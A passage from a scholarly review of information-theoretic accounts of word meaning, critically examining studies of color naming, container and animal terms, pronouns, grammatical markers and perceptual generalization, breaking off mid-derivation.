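Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed that color vocabularies evolve by a kind of annealing, in which beta rises gradually and moves a language toward finer categories. *Information-theoretic principles in semantic and pragmatic communication*, the abstract of an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, describes this as a source of quantitative predictions about change in a single language. Languages surveyed at roughly the same time can't show that any of them has moved along the curve, because the simple ones may have been simple for thousands of years.

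*The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021) tests the idea on Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, using color naming data collected about four decades apart. It finds that the naming system changed over that period and remained close to the theoretical limit of efficiency throughout.

To judge whether this change was remarkable, the study compared it with random drift, which altered the color categories without any pressure for efficiency but kept them structured. They had to stay structured because drift that scattered names at random over the chips would soon produce a useless vocabulary, and any real language would look efficient by comparison. Even with structured categories, drift was unlikely to leave the language as close to the limit as Nafaanra is. To the researchers' knowledge, the study provided the first direct evidence that color naming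 evolves under pressure for efficiency.

The Nafaanra result is much better evidence about change than any comparison of contemporary languages, but it comes from one language. It also supports the general claim of efficiency more firmly than the specific idea of annealing. A language could stay near the curve while moving along it in either direction, and Haynie's evidence that languages lose color words suggests that some have moved toward simpler systems. Ruling out random drift also does not explain what kept Nafaanra efficient. Its speakers may have refined their own categories as they needed to communicate more precisely. But they could also have ended up with an efficient system by adopting color distinctions from a neighboring language, since the WCS languages all lie near the curve.

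## What the color result assumes about perception, need and rival systems

A color vocabulary is efficient only relative to assumptions about which colors people need to talk about and how similar those colors look to them. Zaslavsky and colleagues had to make both assumptions when they scored the languages of the World Color Survey (WCS) in 2018. They also had to choose what to compare the languages with, since a small efficiency loss means little if almost any sensible vocabulary would have one.

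### Need inferred from the names

The need distribution is the assumption most open to attack, because Zaslavsky and colleagues derived it from the color names that their model has to explain. Each language contributed the distribution p(c) over chips c that maximizes

I(W;C) = H(C) − H(C|W),

the information that words carry about chips. Information theorists call such a distribution a capacity-achieving prior.

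This method tends to give a chip a low weight if speakers disagree about its name. But disagreement also makes words uninformative, so the method gives less weight to the colors that a language's words convey worst. A critic could say that the languages look efficient partly for this reason.

Cross-validation addresses only part of the objection, because the same colors may be easy to name in different languages. If speakers of most languages name a strong red consistently and disagree about the same pale blues, a distribution inferred from four fifths of the languages will also favor the remaining fifth.

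A uniform distribution, which treats all chips as equally likely, avoids the problem because it uses no naming data. Zaslavsky and colleagues also tried a distribution based on photographs, adapted from Gibson and colleagues' *Color Naming Across Languages Reflects Color Use* (2017). The table gives the information bottleneck model's average scores with each distribution. Lower is better for the first three.

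| Need distribution | Efficiency loss | gNID | NID | Fitted beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from color names | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| Uniform | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Based on photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.05 |

With uniform need, the efficiency loss rises by only a third, but gNID more than doubles. The claim that languages are close to the limit of efficiency therefore depends much less on the inferred need distribution than does the claim that their categories match the optimal ones. That distribution may reflect what people need to talk about, or it may just feed the pattern of agreement about names back into the model. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about need from outside the naming data.

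### Whether people need warm colors more

Gibson and colleagues looked for such evidence in a large set of photographs in which people had marked the objects. The objects tended to have warm colors (reds and yellows), while the backgrounds were mostly cool (blues and greens). They assumed that people talk about objects more than backgrounds, so they estimated the need for a color from how often it appeared in an object instead of a background.

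They also found that languages communicate warm colors more precisely. Their measure of imprecision is the expected surprisal,

S(c) = −Σ p(w|c) log p(c|w),

where the sum runs over words. It is high if a listener who hears the speaker's word would give the correct chip a low probability. Surprisal was lower for warm colors than for cool ones across the WCS languages, and Gibson and colleagues concluded that vocabularies reflect how useful each color is.

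However, the table shows that the 2018 model fit no better with need estimated from the photographs than with uniform need. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that this is because the photograph-based distribution strongly favors warm colors and gives too little weight to black and white. They also had to interpolate the distribution, since Gibson and colleagues had measured only 80 of the 330 chips.

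In *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need* (2019), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues argued that perception could explain both of Gibson's findings. For each language, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 80 chips into about as many groups as the language had color words. The algorithm used only distances in CIELAB, the color space of the 2018 model, so need played no part in these artificial vocabularies. Yet warm colors had lower surprisal in them too. With the photograph-based distribution, each chip's average surprisal in the artificial vocabularies correlated with its average surprisal in the real ones (0.73). With uniform need, a correlation (0.57) appeared only after the researchers left out the lightest and darkest rows of chips.

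The need estimates from the photographs also correlated at 0.49 with a chip's distance from gray. Useful objects may tend to have vivid colors because vivid colors attract attention, in which case the pattern in the photographs would also have a perceptual cause. But this explanation relies on the layout of CIELAB, and it is less clear that people perceive warmth as a single dimension. *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* reports that people's choices of the warmest and coolest hues did not correlate with each other, so warm and cool may not be opposite ends of one scale.

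Zaslavsky and colleagues nevertheless concluded that need leaves its own mark on color naming. A capacity-achieving prior satisfies

−log p(c) = S(c) + a constant,

so they checked how closely different need distributions come to this relation in real languages. The distribution from the photographs came close, with a correlation of 0.83, although nobody had derived it from color names. A capacity-achieving prior computed from the k-means vocabularies, which reflect only perception, reached just 0.32.

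This evidence is weaker than the two correlations suggest. By Bayes' rule, surprisal can also be written as

S(c) = −log p(c) − D[p(w|c) ‖ q(w)],

where D is the divergence between the names for one chip and the overall frequencies of the words. The term −log p(c) therefore appears in both of the quantities under comparison, which builds in some correlation. It also varies over roughly twice the range in the photograph-based distribution, and that alone would tend to raise the correlation.

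Gibson and colleagues' data from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, are more direct evidence that culture matters. The Tsimane' named colors with relatively low communicative efficiency and were less likely to use color words when describing familiar objects. Their color naming improved for artificially colored objects. The 2018 model uses a single need distribution for all languages, so it cannot represent such differences.

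### A need distribution for each language

Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, estimated need separately for each of the 130 languages in the WCS and an earlier set from Berlin and Kay. They started from the chips that speakers picked as the best example of each color word. Their rate-distortion model measures distortion as squared distance in CIELAB, so the ideal position for a word is the average of the colors it covers, weighted by need. If the best example of a word lies toward one side of its category, speakers presumably talk more about the colors on that side. The method finds the most even need distribution that puts each word's average at its best example.

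The inferred need for some colors was about 30 times that for others, and it was high for the colors of ripe fruits that primates eat. Twomey and colleagues then used each language's need distribution to predict which words speakers would use for all the chips. These predictions were better than those that assumed uniform need in 84 percent of the WCS languages. This method is less circular than the 2018 approach because the best examples and the names come from separate tasks.

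But the method assumes that the vocabulary is efficient, so the need distributions are correct only if the theory is correct. It also relies on the choices of best examples, and critics say the survey's instructions and the uneven saturation of its chips probably influenced those choices. Twomey and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13) between a chip's saturation and its average need.

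Their results suggest that a universal need distribution is a rough approximation. The typical language's need distribution differed from the average across languages nearly as much as that average differed from a uniform distribution. Need distributions were somewhat more similar for languages whose speakers lived closer together or in the same type of natural environment, but belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

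Karajá, a language of Brazil, fits the 2018 model badly, with an efficiency loss of 0.41 and a gNID of 0.51, but Twomey and colleagues report that their model explains its color words well when the language is given its own need distribution. Karajá speakers may really have unusual needs. But a need distribution over 330 chips is flexible enough that it could also improve the fit if the model were wrong for other reasons. Only a record of how often Karajá speakers mention each color would show which explanation is right.

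A later study by Twomey, David Brainard and Joshua Plotkin models how languages add color words. According to the John Templeton Foundation, it assumes that languages divide colors efficiently, so it can't be an independent test of efficiency either.

### Rotated and random vocabularies

To show that real languages are unusually efficient, Zaslavsky and colleagues needed other vocabularies to compare them with. Vocabularies with random naming probabilities would be a poor comparison. Their words typically convey almost nothing, so real languages would easily beat them on informativeness. But conveying so little also puts them near the bottom of the IB curve, where the efficiency loss is small anyway, so they would be hard to beat on efficiency.

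Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore rotated each language's own naming system as their main control. The chart has 40 columns of hues, and they shifted all the names sideways by one column, then by two, and so on up to 39. Each variant changes which hues the names cover but keeps the number of words, the widths of the categories on the chart and the softness of their boundaries.

Ninety-three percent of languages beat all 39 of their rotated variants. The other 7 percent still beat most of theirs, and their best rotation was small. The need distribution came from the unrotated names and so might have favored them, but with uniform need the share of languages that beat all their variants rose to 98 percent.

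Rotation changes efficiency only because the chips lie unevenly in color space. If they formed a regular ring, all 40 versions would be equally efficient. The test is therefore good evidence that real categories are in the right places, given their shapes. It doesn't show whether categories of a different shape or number would be as efficient.

The supplement to the 2018 study has a more varied control. Zaslavsky and colleagues picked random chips as the centers of categories and gave each category a random spread in CIELAB. The probability of using a word falls with distance from its center. They generated 1,800 such vocabularies, 100 for each size from 3 to 20 words.

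| Vocabularies | Need distribution | Efficiency loss | gNID | NID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real languages | Inferred | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Random categories | Inferred | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Real languages | Uniform | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Random categories | Uniform | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Real languages are more efficient on average than random vocabularies, but the two groups overlap. If both sets of losses followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviations, a random vocabulary would be more efficient than a real one about one time in nine with inferred need, and one time in six with uniform need. The last column is a bigger problem for the model because, with uniform need, the maps of the most common names in real languages resemble their optimal systems less closely than the random maps resemble theirs.

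These controls leave out the most serious rivals, which would be vocabularies with compact, well-placed categories that arose without pressure for efficient communication. The k-means vocabularies from 2019 are an obvious candidate, but Zaslavsky and colleagues used them only to study surprisal and didn't measure their efficiency loss. The controls also include few close neighbors of real systems, such as English with only the boundary between blue and green moved. Testing them would show whether a language's individual boundaries are efficient or only its general layout.

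### How similar colors look

The model represents the similarity of colors through CIELAB and the variance of the speaker's belief around each chip. Zaslavsky and colleagues changed each in turn. Earlier studies had used a variance of 500, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 units instead of 8.

| Perceptual model | Efficiency loss | gNID | NID | Fitted beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
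| CIELAB, variance 64 (main model) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| CIELUV | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| CIELAB, variance 36 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| CIELAB, variance 500 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.77 |

The choice between CIELAB and CIELUV hardly affects the scores. The variance matters more, but a lower efficiency loss at a variance of 36 is no reason to prefer that value, because, as in the animal example, every vocabulary would be perfectly efficient if speakers had no uncertainty. gNID is lowest at 64, the value Zaslavsky and colleagues had chosen based on how well people can tell colors apart.

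The variance also affects how strongly speakers appear to favor accuracy over simplicity. With a variance of 500, one bit of accuracy is worth 1.77 bits of complexity instead of 1.03. So the conclusion that languages only slightly favor accuracy holds only if the speaker's uncertainty about color is small.

In another test, they multiplied the probabilities in every meaning by small random factors, and the scores hardly changed. This rules out sensitivity to random noise but not to a systematic error in the color space. Language itself could cause such an error, since people's color words influence how similar they judge colors to be. Zaslavsky and colleagues think a serious bias is unlikely because the same space works for such different languages. They also point to evidence that infants who cannot yet speak distinguish colors in ways that resemble common categories in the WCS.

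### Color categories from photographs of objects

Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, tried to derive color categories without a model of perceived similarity. They asked which groups of hues would best help someone identify an object from its color. In their variant of the information bottleneck, each hue always gets the same word. Complexity is the entropy of the words, H(W), and accuracy is the information that the words carry about the type of object.

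Their data came from COCO, a collection of photographs with labeled objects. From roughly 800,000 image segments, they kept about 80,000 objects of fairly uniform color in 18 classes, such as apples, bananas and oranges. They reduced each object's color to one of 30 hues, ignoring lightness and saturation, so the method could not have found categories like black, white or brown.

The first categories to emerge were roughly reddish purples, greens and blues. No number of categories stood out as best, and Tan and colleagues call the results "not conclusive". Even all 30 hues together supplied only about 0.12 bits of information about the object, whereas identifying one of 18 equally common classes takes 4.2 bits. Tan and colleagues suggest that a more natural task, such as judging whether a banana is ripe, might give better results.

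They also point out that their method does not represent similarity between hues, so it is as likely to group distant hues as neighboring ones. In the 2018 model, overlapping beliefs about similar colors prevent this, which shows how heavily that model relies on CIELAB. But because the data contain so little information, the method's failure is weak evidence about whether people's need to identify objects shapes their color words.

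### From a representative speaker to real pairs

The 2018 model pools the answers of all the speakers of a language into one naming system. Among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania, such a system would not match how any one person names colors. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) discusses a study in which the average Hadza speaker named only about half of 23 colored tiles. Each tile received about eight different names on average, not counting "don't know", which was the most common response. Monolingual Tsimane' speakers also give idiosyncratic answers for less frequent color words, according to *Color naming in Tsimane’–Spanish bilinguals*.

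Yet the Hadza answers followed a clear pattern. When a speaker used one word for several tiles, those tiles all fell within one color category common in the world's languages 74 percent of the time. Each speaker had some but not all of these categories, so the full set existed only across the community.

Christoph Witzel objected that the saturation of the tiles could explain the pattern. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that speakers were more likely to name saturated tiles and to agree on their names, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.74. They replied that saturation doesn't explain how speakers grouped the tiles, or why Somali and English speakers agreed more than the Hadza about the same tiles. The link between saturation and agreement is still a problem for the 2018 model, because a need distribution based on agreement may partly measure saturation.

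Pooling can also hide failures of communication. Suppose half of a community uses the four animal words as English speakers do, while the other half swaps *hare* with *rabbit* and *crow* with *raven*. In the pooled data, *hare* and *rabbit* look like synonyms, as do *crow* and *raven*. The pooled system has a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 1 bit, which puts it exactly on the IB curve. But whenever a speaker from one half names an animal, a listener from the other half will think of the similar one instead.

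Brown and Lindsey (2023), in *The color communication game*, studied 70 English-speaking and 63 Somali-speaking pairs of real people. A sender named each of 30 colors with a single term, and a receiver chose the color she thought the sender had seen. English speakers used about 21 terms each, and Somali speakers between 10 and 11.

Brown and Lindsey first calculated how much information each pair should be able to share, based only on the names the two people had given. This is the mutual information between the sender's color and the color the receiver would choose, so it differs from both complexity and accuracy in the 2018 model. The calculation assumes that a receiver picks at random among the colors she had called by the sender's term, or among all 30 if she hadn't used the term. The mutual information can be at most the logarithm of the number of terms in the receiver's vocabulary.

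Pairs in both languages fell about 1.7 bits below that ceiling. For a typical English speaker, this is like having six or seven perfectly shared categories instead of 21. The English speakers then played again, knowing that someone would have to identify the colors from their words. They used about five more terms each, but the calculated information between partners did not rise significantly, because partners often chose different new terms.

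In the actual game, receivers picked the correct color more often than these assumptions predicted. Somali pairs did 1.9 times as well as predicted. People understood words they had not used themselves. For example, English speakers used 19 different terms for a group of teal colors, and receivers still chose suitable colors. The 1.7-bit gap therefore overstates how badly people communicate. It also doesn't contradict the small efficiency losses of the 2018 model, whose listener knows how the whole community uses every word.

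Receivers also tended to choose typical examples. Brown and Lindsey suggest that a receiver who hears "blue" may avoid dark blue because the sender could have said "navy". The 2018 model's Bayesian listener might make similar choices if it had to pick a single chip, since it gives more probability to colors that more people call by that word.

When people received their own words back, they did worse than predicted. They may have forgotten which colors they had named, or the range of colors they used each word for may have shifted between the two parts of the game. If it shifted, even one person's naming system varies over time, and a survey in which people name each color only once can't detect this.

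## Names for containers and animals, and grammatical categories

The color model relies on CIELAB, a ready-made map of how similar colors look. No such map exists for bottles, birds or pronouns. To apply the information bottleneck to them, researchers have to construct the meanings themselves, estimate how often people need each one, and decide which alternative systems to compare with the real ones.

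### Bottles, boxes and tubes

Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, applied the model to names for household containers. They used data that an earlier research team had collected with 192 photographs. In that work, 65 Dutch speakers sorted the photographs into piles by overall likeness, and could group the piles into larger clusters. The more people put two containers together, the higher the pair's similarity score, sim. The universe U is the set of containers itself, and a speaker who has container c in mind holds the belief

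m(u) ∝ exp(γ × sim(c,u)),

where 1/γ is the standard deviation of the similarity scores. A container that scores one standard deviation higher than another therefore gets 2.7 times as much probability. In the color model, the spread of the speaker's belief reflected how well people tell colors apart. Here it is a convention, and Zaslavsky and colleagues say that the representation still needs validation.

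The names came from 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers, and 30 bilinguals who named all the containers once in each language. The need distribution was again inferred from naming, this time by averaging the least informative distributions of the two monolingual groups.

| Naming system | Efficiency loss | gNID |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, monolinguals | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dutch, bilinguals | 0.17 | 0.12 |
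| Dutch, shuffled | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| French, monolinguals | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| French, bilinguals | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| French, shuffled | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The fitted beta was about 1.2 for all four real systems. The shuffled rows are averages over 10,000 variants of each monolingual system, made by randomly reassigning its naming probabilities among the containers. Each language scored better than all of its variants on both measures. This test is much easier to pass than the rotation of color names, which kept neighboring hues together. Shuffling can leave one word covering a bottle, a box and a tube, so almost any vocabulary that groups similar objects should pass.

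The low gNID is more impressive, because it means that the categories in the optimal systems, and the softness of their boundaries, roughly match those in the actual languages. The optimal systems include one category much like Dutch *fles* and French *bouteille* (bottle) and another like *doos* and *boîte* (box), though both are a little too narrow. They also separate *bouteille* from *flacon*, as French does. Even the optimal system fitted to Dutch makes this distinction, although Dutch itself does not.

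Two features of the design could have inflated the model's fit. First, the need distribution came from the same two languages whose container names the model had to explain. Zaslavsky and colleagues report similar results with uniform need, though the fit was poorer. Second, the sorters may have been thinking of Dutch words as they made their piles. Earlier research found that speakers of different languages differ only slightly in how similar they judge containers to be, and the model fits French about as well as Dutch. But French and Dutch name containers in much the same way, so a language that names them very differently would be a stronger test.

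The bilinguals' two vocabularies are closer to each other than the two monolingual vocabularies are. Zaslavsky and colleagues asked whether this convergence reduces the complexity of maintaining two languages. They compared a speaker who picks at random between the two monolingual systems with one who picks at random between the two bilingual systems, and found that complexity was 0.16 percent lower for the second speaker. They suggest that such reductions could add up across the vocabulary, but a reduction this small is weak evidence that efficiency causes the convergence.

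### The order of animal categories

For animals, the same study tested a prediction about the order in which languages add words, because it had no detailed naming data to score. In 1984 Cecil Brown, drawing on 144 languages, proposed that languages acquire general words for animals in stages. They start with none, then add words for fish, bird and snake in any order, and then words for mammal and "wug" (worms and small insects), again in any order. Critics objected that Brown's data were not accurate enough, and Zaslavsky and colleagues treat the scheme as a rough summary of tendencies.

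The meanings come from a database in which Dutch speakers listed features of animals, such as "is big" or "is edible". It covers 113 kinds of animal and 757 features. The universe here is the set of features, not the set of animals, and the meaning of *cat* is the distribution of features that people listed for cats. Accuracy therefore measures how much a word reveals about an animal's features. The need for each animal is proportional to how familiar people rated it.

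Along the IB curve, fish separate from all other animals first. The next system has fish, wugs and a joint category of birds and mammals, which accounts for 80 percent of use. Birds and mammals separate in the third step. None of these systems has a category for snakes, although the database includes them.

Brown's scheme implies six orderings, since fish, bird and snake should each come before both mammal and wug. The model reproduces two, fish before mammal and fish before wug. Birds and mammals appear together, and the other three orderings fail. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the features reflect a Western view of animals, which may be why wugs come early and snakes are missing. That is plausible, but the match with folk taxonomies is loose, and the mismatches could come from the features, the need distribution or the theory.

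The successive levels of the sequence could also describe a hierarchy within one language, since an English speaker can call the same creature a *robin*, a *bird* or an *animal*. Zaslavsky and colleagues speculate that speakers might have a mental hierarchy that reflects the history of their language. They cite an experiment by James Boster in which English speakers, asked to sort colors into successively finer piles, reproduced much of Berlin and Kay's order of color terms.

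### I, you and we

Grammatical categories are further from perception, but linguists can list all the possibilities. *Let's talk (efficiently) about us* (Zaslavsky, Maldonado and Culbertson, 2021) studies personal pronouns. It uses 11 referents, made by combining the speaker, the addressee and others into groups of one, two, or more than two. Māori has a separate form for each. English uses *we* for four of them: the speaker with one other person, with several others, with the addressee, and with the addressee and others. The 11 referents can be divided among pronouns in 678,570 ways, but languages use very few of these.

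Many languages use the same pronoun for "you and I" as for other groups that include the speaker, as English does with "we". According to a well-known generalization by the linguist Arnold Zwicky, no language uses its pronoun for plural "you" or "they" to mean "you and I". Linguists have usually explained this gap by a strict rule of grammar. Zaslavsky and colleagues asked whether efficiency could account for it.

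Five binary features describe each referent, three for who is in the group and two for its size. The speaker's belief falls off exponentially with the distance between referents. This distance is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. In one version of the model, all features have equal weight. In the other, the "egocentric" version, the weights are 16 for whether the speaker is in the group, 1 for whether the addressee is, 0.1 for whether others are, and 1 for size.

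English uses "we" for both "you and I" and "I and someone else", but not for "you and someone else". With equal weights, "you and I" is at a distance of 2 from each of the other two meanings, so similarity gives no reason to prefer this grouping. With egocentric weights, it is 1.1 from "I and someone else" and 16.1 from "you and someone else". A listener therefore loses a lot of accuracy if one pronoun covers both "you and I" and "you and someone else".

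Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated the need distribution from pronoun frequencies in English, Spanish and Mandarin texts and conversations. These frequencies don't show how often *we* refers to each of its four referents, so they chose the most even distribution that fits the frequencies, which gives each referent a quarter of the total for *we*. They then averaged the results over the three languages.

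They tested ten attested systems from a range of language families and two invented ones that break Zwicky's generalization, and scored each by its gap from the optimum, as in the color study. In the egocentric version, nine of the ten attested systems have a gap close to zero, and the two invented ones have clearly larger gaps. In the equal-weight version, the invented systems are as efficient as the attested ones. All ten attested systems also beat most of their 300 shuffled variants in both versions.

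Efficiency alone therefore does not explain Zwicky's generalization. The bias toward the speaker accounts for most of it, and the modelers set the strength of that bias by hand. They found similar results with other weights, but the speaker always counted at least two and a half times as much as the addressee. Some outside evidence, including studies of how children acquire pronouns, supports such a bias. The model shows that a soft bias is enough, without a grammatical rule that forbids certain systems.

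A soft bias also allows exceptions. The tenth system, from the Athabaskan language Slave, uses the same pronoun for groups with and without the speaker, and scores poorly in the egocentric version. It occurs in only about six languages, all in one family. Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on a collection of 265 pronoun and agreement paradigms that distinguishes only eight referents. Every system that occurs at least six times in this collection is highly efficient, and the inefficient ones are rare.

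### Number, tense and source of information

Mollica, Bacon and colleagues (2021), in *The forms and meanings of grammatical markers support efficient communication*, studied obligatory markers such as the English plural *-s*. They covered number, tense and evidentiality, which is the marking of how a speaker knows something, for instance by seeing it or by hearing about it. They made different choices for each:

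| | Number | Tense | Evidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 to 10 items | 7 intervals, from remote past to remote future | 6 sources, from sight to quoted speech |
| Speaker's uncertainty | Based on errors when people estimate quantities quickly | Probability halves at minor boundaries and falls tenfold at major ones | Same rule as for tense |
| Need | Falls with the square of the number | Social media posts and frequencies of English time adverbs | One text collection in Cuzco Quechua |
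| Languages | 37 | 157 | 184 |
| Distinct systems among them | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Ways to divide the universe | 115,975 | 877 | 203 |

Complexity is again I(M;W). In the need distribution for number, the topic is a single item about 65 percent of the time, so a system with only singular and plural, as in Russian, has a complexity of 0.94 bits. Mollica and colleagues measure efficiency as the straight-line distance between a system and the curve on a plot of complexity against expected distortion, which differs from the measure in the color study.

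| Language | Distinctions | Complexity | Expected distortion | Distance from curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Past / everything else | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Wolof | Past / present / future | 1.52 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Hixkaryana | Three degrees of past / everything else | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Quechua | Perceived / inferred or assumed / reported | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | Seen / everything else | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

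Most real systems lie closer to the curve than other possible systems do. Mollica and colleagues consider the evidence strong for number and tense and weaker for evidentiality. Hixkaryana, a language of Brazil, is the one clear outlier for tense. Its extra past tenses make its tense system 0.41 bits more complex than that of Japanese but reduce distortion by only 0.05 bits, because it still doesn't distinguish the present from the future.

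The comparison is a weaker test than the large numbers of alternatives suggest. Most of the 877 possible tense systems group distant times, such as the remote past and the near future, in one tense but exclude times between them. Only 64 keep each tense in one unbroken stretch of time. Comparing real languages with those 64 would show whether the languages place their tense boundaries efficiently. Many languages in the samples also have no obligatory marker for the feature being studied. Like a language with one color word, they are efficient by default, so they don't support the claim that languages are shaped by efficiency.

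The results for evidentiality depend the most on the modelers' choices. The six sources come from a typology of evidential systems, and their order comes from a cross-linguistic survey of how grammars mark evidence. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik give a general warning that when linguists build a meaning space from the way languages group meanings, the space is not independent of the pattern it is supposed to explain. CIELAB has less of this problem because it is based on judgments of how colors look.

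The need distribution also matters, for example in the case of Turkish. Quechua uses one marker for everything perceived, so Mollica and colleagues could not tell from the texts how often speakers relied on sight rather than another sense, and they split the total evenly between the two. This makes the two Turkish categories about equally frequent, which gives the highest complexity possible with two categories. If four fifths of statements rested on sight, the complexity would be 0.72 bits instead of 1.00. The curve would also move, so only a new calculation could show whether Turkish would still be an outlier.

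Mollica and colleagues also connect complexity with word length. When every meaning has a single marker, complexity equals the entropy of the markers, which is a lower limit on the average length of a code for them. The ideal code gives a marker with probability p a length of −log₂ p, so frequent markers should be short. As this predicts, languages that leave one tense unmarked overwhelmingly leave the most frequent one unmarked. Marker lengths fit the prediction less consistently. The correlation between actual and ideal lengths is 0.88 for Zulu's five tenses, 0.16 for the four number categories of the Australian language Murrinh-Patha, and −0.09 for the four evidential categories of Barasano, a language of Colombia. Many other languages have a perfect correlation, but with two markers a correlation can only be 1 or −1.

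### Here, there and from there

Words for places, such as *here*, are a clearer example of a meaning space adjusted to the languages. *An information-theoretic approach to the typology of spatial demonstratives* (Chen, Futrell and Mahowald, 2023) uses a grid of nine meanings, which combine three distances with being at a place, going to it or coming from it. For the nearest distance, English once had *here*, *hither* and *hence*, but now uses *here* for both being at a place and going to it, and *from here* for coming from it.

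Of 21,146 possible systems, those found in more than 200 languages lie near the curve, under suitable assumptions about need and about the penalty for confusing meanings. In the best fit, "at" lies between "to" and "from", and the penalty is greater for confusing "from" with "at" than for confusing "to" with "at". Chen and colleagues cite independent evidence that people treat goals and sources of movement differently. But they chose the penalties partly for their fit to the languages, so the languages' closeness to the curve isn't an independent test of efficiency.

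Even with these costs, the information bottleneck allows a language to use one word for "at" and "to" when a place is near, but one word for "to" and "from" when it is far. Real languages usually merge the same meanings at every distance. Chen and colleagues explained the data better by adding a third term that rewards consistency.

### Complexity as the length of a description

An older measure of complexity might capture such regularity more directly. It assumes that people represent concepts as formulas in a "language of thought", a mental code with a few basic symbols and rules for combining them. The complexity of a word is the length of the shortest formula that expresses its meaning. For example, "all A are B" can be written as A ⊆ B or, at greater length, as a statement that the set of As that are not B is empty, and only the shorter formula counts. The complexity of a vocabulary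 is the sum of the complexities of its words.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe an analysis of quantifiers that uses this measure. Basic quantifiers such as *some*, *every* and *few* are monotone. For example, "many students own a red car" implies "many students own a car", and "few students own a car" implies "few students own a red car". "An even number of" supports neither kind of inference. The analysis covers all small situations with different numbers of As and Bs, treats them as equally likely, and gives the listener partial credit for guessing a situation similar to the speaker's. Artificial vocabularies with more monotone quantifiers came closer to the best trade-off between description length and communicative success. People and neural networks also learn monotone quantifiers more easily, so this result alone doesn't show that communication is the reason basic quantifiers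 are monotone.

The second case is modals such as *must* and *may*. A modal has a force, which is strong (*must*) or weak (*may*), and a flavor, such as epistemic (what the evidence shows), deontic (what the rules require) or circumstantial (what the circumstances allow). Two forces and three flavors give six combinations, and a modal could express any of the 63 non-empty sets of these combinations. Under a proposed universal, force and flavor are independent, so a modal that can express weak epistemic and strong deontic meanings can also express strong epistemic and weak deontic ones. Only 21 of the 63 sets satisfy this universal.

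Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) tested this on 27 languages, estimating need from an annotated English corpus. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that every modal in every optimal vocabulary satisfied the universal, and that real languages were closer to optimal than artificial ones.

A calculation with the same need distribution shows that the two measures of complexity can rank vocabularies in opposite orders. Suppose a language has two modals, one for all weak meanings and one for all strong meanings. Each takes one symbol to describe, for a total of 2, and the IB complexity is 0.91 bits. Now suppose that one modal covers strong epistemic, weak deontic and weak circumstantial meanings, and the other covers the rest. Each needs a formula with four symbols, for a total of 8, but the IB complexity is slightly lower, at 0.87 bits.

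As in the toy example of hares and rabbits, the information bottleneck favors the sensible vocabulary only if the speaker's beliefs about similar meanings overlap. This assumption is natural for colors, but it is less obvious that a speaker who means "must" gives some probability to "may". Description length doesn't require this assumption and, unlike the information bottleneck, it penalizes synonyms.

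But description length depends on which symbols the modeler treats as basic. The grammar for quantifiers includes an operator for the remainder after division, so "an even number of" has a fairly short formula. A symbol for evenness would make it shorter. Researchers can try to infer the basic symbols from how people learn concepts, but they need a different set for each domain. In these studies, a word either can or cannot express a given meaning, so description length also can't explain soft categories, which were the information bottleneck's main success with color.

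The basic information bottleneck also fails for number words like those of English, but for a different reason. A language that counts in tens and one that counts in twenties can both name every number exactly, so they have the same complexity and accuracy when the range of numbers and the need for each number are the same. To explain why languages favor some number systems over others, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik turn to studies that weigh the number of basic words against the length of the expressions built from them, and to work on how regular the grammar is.

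## Category learning and confusion errors in individual people and vision models

Rate-distortion theory can describe how one person learns categories or mistakes one thing for another, as well as how a community names things. For one person, information passes from the senses to a response instead of from a speaker to a listener. *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (Bates and Jacobs, 2020) suggests that the need for efficient compression shapes perception and memory in many of the same ways that it shapes engineered systems. Researchers don't know in advance how much each mistake matters to a person. They often infer this from the mistakes themselves, so the theory is hard to test even though it is easy to fit to data.

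### Why confusions fall off exponentially

A bird that has eaten a poisonous butterfly will avoid others that look similar. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for such generalization: the tendency to treat two stimuli alike falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". Shepard explained the law as inference, since the bird has to guess which other butterflies are poisonous. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the law from limited capacity instead.

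Sims's observer meets a stimulus x and perceives it as x̂, at a cost L(x,x̂). She minimizes her expected cost, but her percepts can carry only a limited amount of information about the stimuli. This is Shannon's problem, so she should minimize that information plus beta times the expected cost. If the overall frequency q(x̂) of each percept is held fixed, she has to minimize the following sum for each stimulus:

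Σ p(x̂|x) × {ln [p(x̂|x) / q(x̂)] + beta × L(x,x̂)}.

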